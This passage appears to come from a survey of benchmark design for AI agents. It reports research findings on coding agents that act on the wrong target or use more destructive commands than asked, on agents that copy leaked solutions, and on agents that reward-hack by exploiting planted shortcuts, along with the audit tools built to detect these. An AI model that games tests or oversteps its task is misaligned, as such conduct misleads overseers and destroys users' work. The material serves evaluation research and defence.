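Three simple programs attempted the 45 hidden-requirement tasks that had a valid answer:

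| Program | Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Recommends the most popular unread book that fits the opening request | 3 |
| Popularity | Asks one question about every field, then proposes the most popular matches until the user accepts one | 28 |
| Elimination | Asks the same question, then uses each rejection to rule out possible requirements | 43 |

Popularity alone produced only 3 successes. The 28 successes also depended on a broad question and repeated proposals. Even so, four language models averaged only 28.3% on these tasks, less than half the popularity program's 62.2%. In 78% of their failures, the model recommended a book it had never proposed to the user.

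The popularity program is a fair baseline because it uses only information and actions that the models also have. It doesn't infer why the user rejected a book, so a model's score is evidence of that inference only if it beats the program's. When instructed to propose a book before recommending it, the models scored between 48% and 62% on a subset where the program scored 60%. When the prompt also included an explanation of what refusals and rejections meant, they scored between 71% and 83%, and three of the four models clearly beat the program.

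A designer can lower the score of a simple strategy that relies on a default by making that default wrong more often. Narasimhan and Narasimhan chose hidden requirements that excluded at least half of the books meeting the revealed ones. They also avoided revealing facts that would give away hidden ones, such as British English when the hidden country was the United Kingdom.

Excluding half of the books would not be enough by itself to rule out guessing. If a share q of the matching books is acceptable, n random proposals include at least one acceptable book with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For four proposals, that probability is 94% when q is one half and 34% when q is one tenth.

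The designer can also limit the number of proposals. Counting only successes with at most three rejections cut the popularity program's score to 31%, but also cut the elimination program's score from 96% to 62%. A strict limit therefore penalises agents that reason well but need several attempts. Another option is to include more requests whose most popular matches fail the hidden requirement. These should not make up the whole benchmark, or avoiding popular books would become a shortcut.

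### Keeping the answer out of the question

The wording of a question can also help an agent guess. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, generated 96 questions about the records of a simulated company, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. A language model phrased the questions under several controls:

- The model received the people, date and type of event involved, but never the correct answer.
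- A program rejected any question that contained the answer, the identifier of a relevant document or a phrase that hinted at what should have happened. After repeated rejections, it used a neutral template.
- The questions about missing events included both events that had happened and events that had not. Otherwise, an agent could score well by always answering that nothing happened.
- The generator limited how many questions concerned the same person or type of event, and shuffled the final set.

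To test these controls, Flynt compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers with and without access to the company's documents. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Type of question | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| What a person could have known at a given time | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Whether one event caused another | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Whether an event happened | 0.487 | 0.359 |

The score of 0.487 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two equally common answers, which is what the controls should produce. Flynt attributes the other scores without documents largely to regularities in the phrasing, so the controls did not remove every cue. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the documents did not help the model on most questions. A stronger agent might clearly benefit from them.

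GroundEval also scores the record of the agent's work. For questions about whether an event happened, the answer counts for 30% of the score and the search behind it counts for 70%. An agent that correctly answers "no" without looking in the right places therefore loses much of the credit.

### Coding agents that guess the target

A wrong guess about a book does little harm, but a coding agent that guesses which branch to delete can destroy someone's work. UnderSpecBench, the benchmark of 69 software-maintenance tasks by Ji and colleagues, therefore has several possible outcomes:

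- In a safe success, the agent performs the intended action on the intended object and does nothing more.
- In a wrong-target outcome, it acts on a different object.
- In an overscope outcome, it goes further than the task requires, for example by using a more destructive command. This can happen together with a wrong target.
- If the agent doesn't act, a judging model records whether it asked a question, refused or merely stopped with a plan or report.

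Across five combinations of model and coding tool, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted involved a wrong target, overscope or both. As the target went from fully specified to very vague, the wrong-target rate in these runs rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, and the overscope rate from 31.4% to 87.0%. The agents still acted in 59.5% of all runs with the vaguest target, compared with 70.9% with the clearest.

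The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake could affect other people. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the environment was contained and 64.0% when it was shared or in live use. Overscope was most common on tasks where one change affects a whole system, such as editing settings that control web traffic or monitoring. It occurred in 60% to 77% of runs on those tasks and in at most 38% of runs on other tasks.

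| Model and coding tool | Safe success (%) | Wrong target or overscope (%) | Asked a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

DeepSeek-v4 had the highest number of safe successes of these three because it acted most often, but it also did the most damage. A leaderboard that counted only successes would rank it first. AM-Bench avoids a similar problem by scoring completion and compliance separately.

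These outcomes don't show whether a safe success was grounded. Even with the vaguest target, a few of the agents that acted succeeded safely. Some may have found a clue in the project, and others may have picked the right object by luck. A designer would have to check what each agent read before it acted.

### Instruction leaks among other faults

A leaked instruction is one of several ways a benchmark can give credit for the wrong thing. Shao and colleagues group these faults by what the benchmark exposes. The kitchen examples are invented.

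| What the benchmark exposes | Kitchen example |
|---|---|
| The answer | The instruction includes "blue", or a public website lists the correct plates. |
| Hidden files or settings | The robot can open the scorer's list of correct plates. |
| How the tasks were generated | The correct plate is always nearest the door. |
| Feedback during the run | The robot tries each plate until the scorer reports a pass. |
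| A faulty scorer | The scorer records a pass even if the toast never moves. |

Feedback during the run is sometimes appropriate. τ-Rec-Books, for example, is designed to test how an agent proposes one book after another. In a test of sight, however, an agent that can try one plate after another may pass without seeing the right one.

Their audit method, HackDetect, uses a language model to examine the records of finished runs. It flags a run only if the benchmark exposed something, this affected the result, and the result received credit it did not deserve. An agent that opens a file of answers but doesn't use them is not flagged. The size of the effect is the difference between two scores on the same task:

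G = score with the shortcut − score without it

If a robot succeeds in 95% of episodes when the instruction includes "blue" and in 60% when it doesn't, G is 35 percentage points. This is a fair estimate only if the place setting still shows which plate is correct and the shorter instruction doesn't itself confuse the robot.

Shao and colleagues calculated G for five cases and found gaps of 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from a scorer that gave full marks to an empty submission. In another case, the order of the variables in a generated dataset revealed which ones could cause others, and using this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. These cases show that the effect can be large, but they don't establish its typical size.

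The audit covered 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. The share of flagged runs ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67.0% on Frontier Science, where agents often found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. The 67.0% counts only runs that passed, and the 331 flagged runs make up about 34% of all 960 attempts. For five other benchmarks, the researchers examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so an average across all 15 would be misleading.

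### Searching for shortcuts before and during a test

Designers can look for these faults before agents find them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, and it achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. This shows that an agent could get such scores dishonestly, but not that the agents on the leaderboards did.

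Wang and colleagues then had another agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The same cycle of repairing and searching again would suit instruction leaks.

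Another approach is to plant a shortcut and see which agents take it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a public test set and a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can look up their earlier values. The hidden test set contains only new users or devices, so the lookup is useless there.

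Two judging models classified an average of 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning that the final solution relied on the shortcut. In the two tasks that required a numerical prediction, the median error rose by 1.005 from the public to the hidden test in these runs and by only 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference does not independently confirm their verdicts.

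"Reward hacking" may be too strong a term for some of these runs. Looking up earlier values is ordinary practice when the same users will return, and half the runs had no warning against shortcuts in the prompt. But including a warning reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so its absence doesn't explain most of the behaviour.

### What the record leaves out

Audits of recorded runs depend on the accuracy of the judge. On 53 Frontier Science runs labelled by people, HackDetect missed 9 of the 38 in which the agent copied a solution and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent derived one. In BaitBench, the two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. They agreed least on a task with nothing to learn from the data, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%.

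A judge that reads only the agent's final account can miss even more. Flynt gave two language models a well-written but incorrect answer, and they scored it 0.90 and 0.85. According to the record, the agent had never opened the document that disproved the answer. The judges had received neither the record nor the correct answer, so this result is a good reason to give them the record, but not to stop using language models as judges.

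Some shortcuts leave no evidence in the record. The other 3 labelled Frontier Science runs contained answers recalled from memory without any tools, which HackDetect was not designed to flag. Agents' remarks are also an unreliable guide. Most agents in BaitBench mentioned the shortcut or questioned their method in the large majority of runs where they used it, but Kimi K2.5 showed no such awareness in 47.1% of its 34 runs. Flynt acknowledges that a log of tool calls also omits anything the developers put into the prompt beforehand.

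Even a complete record of the information that reached the agent doesn't show whether the agent used it. If the toast robot's camera captures the laid place in every episode, a success that comes from habit will look as if the robot relied on the image. Detecting the habit still requires a second version of the task in which a different plate is correct.
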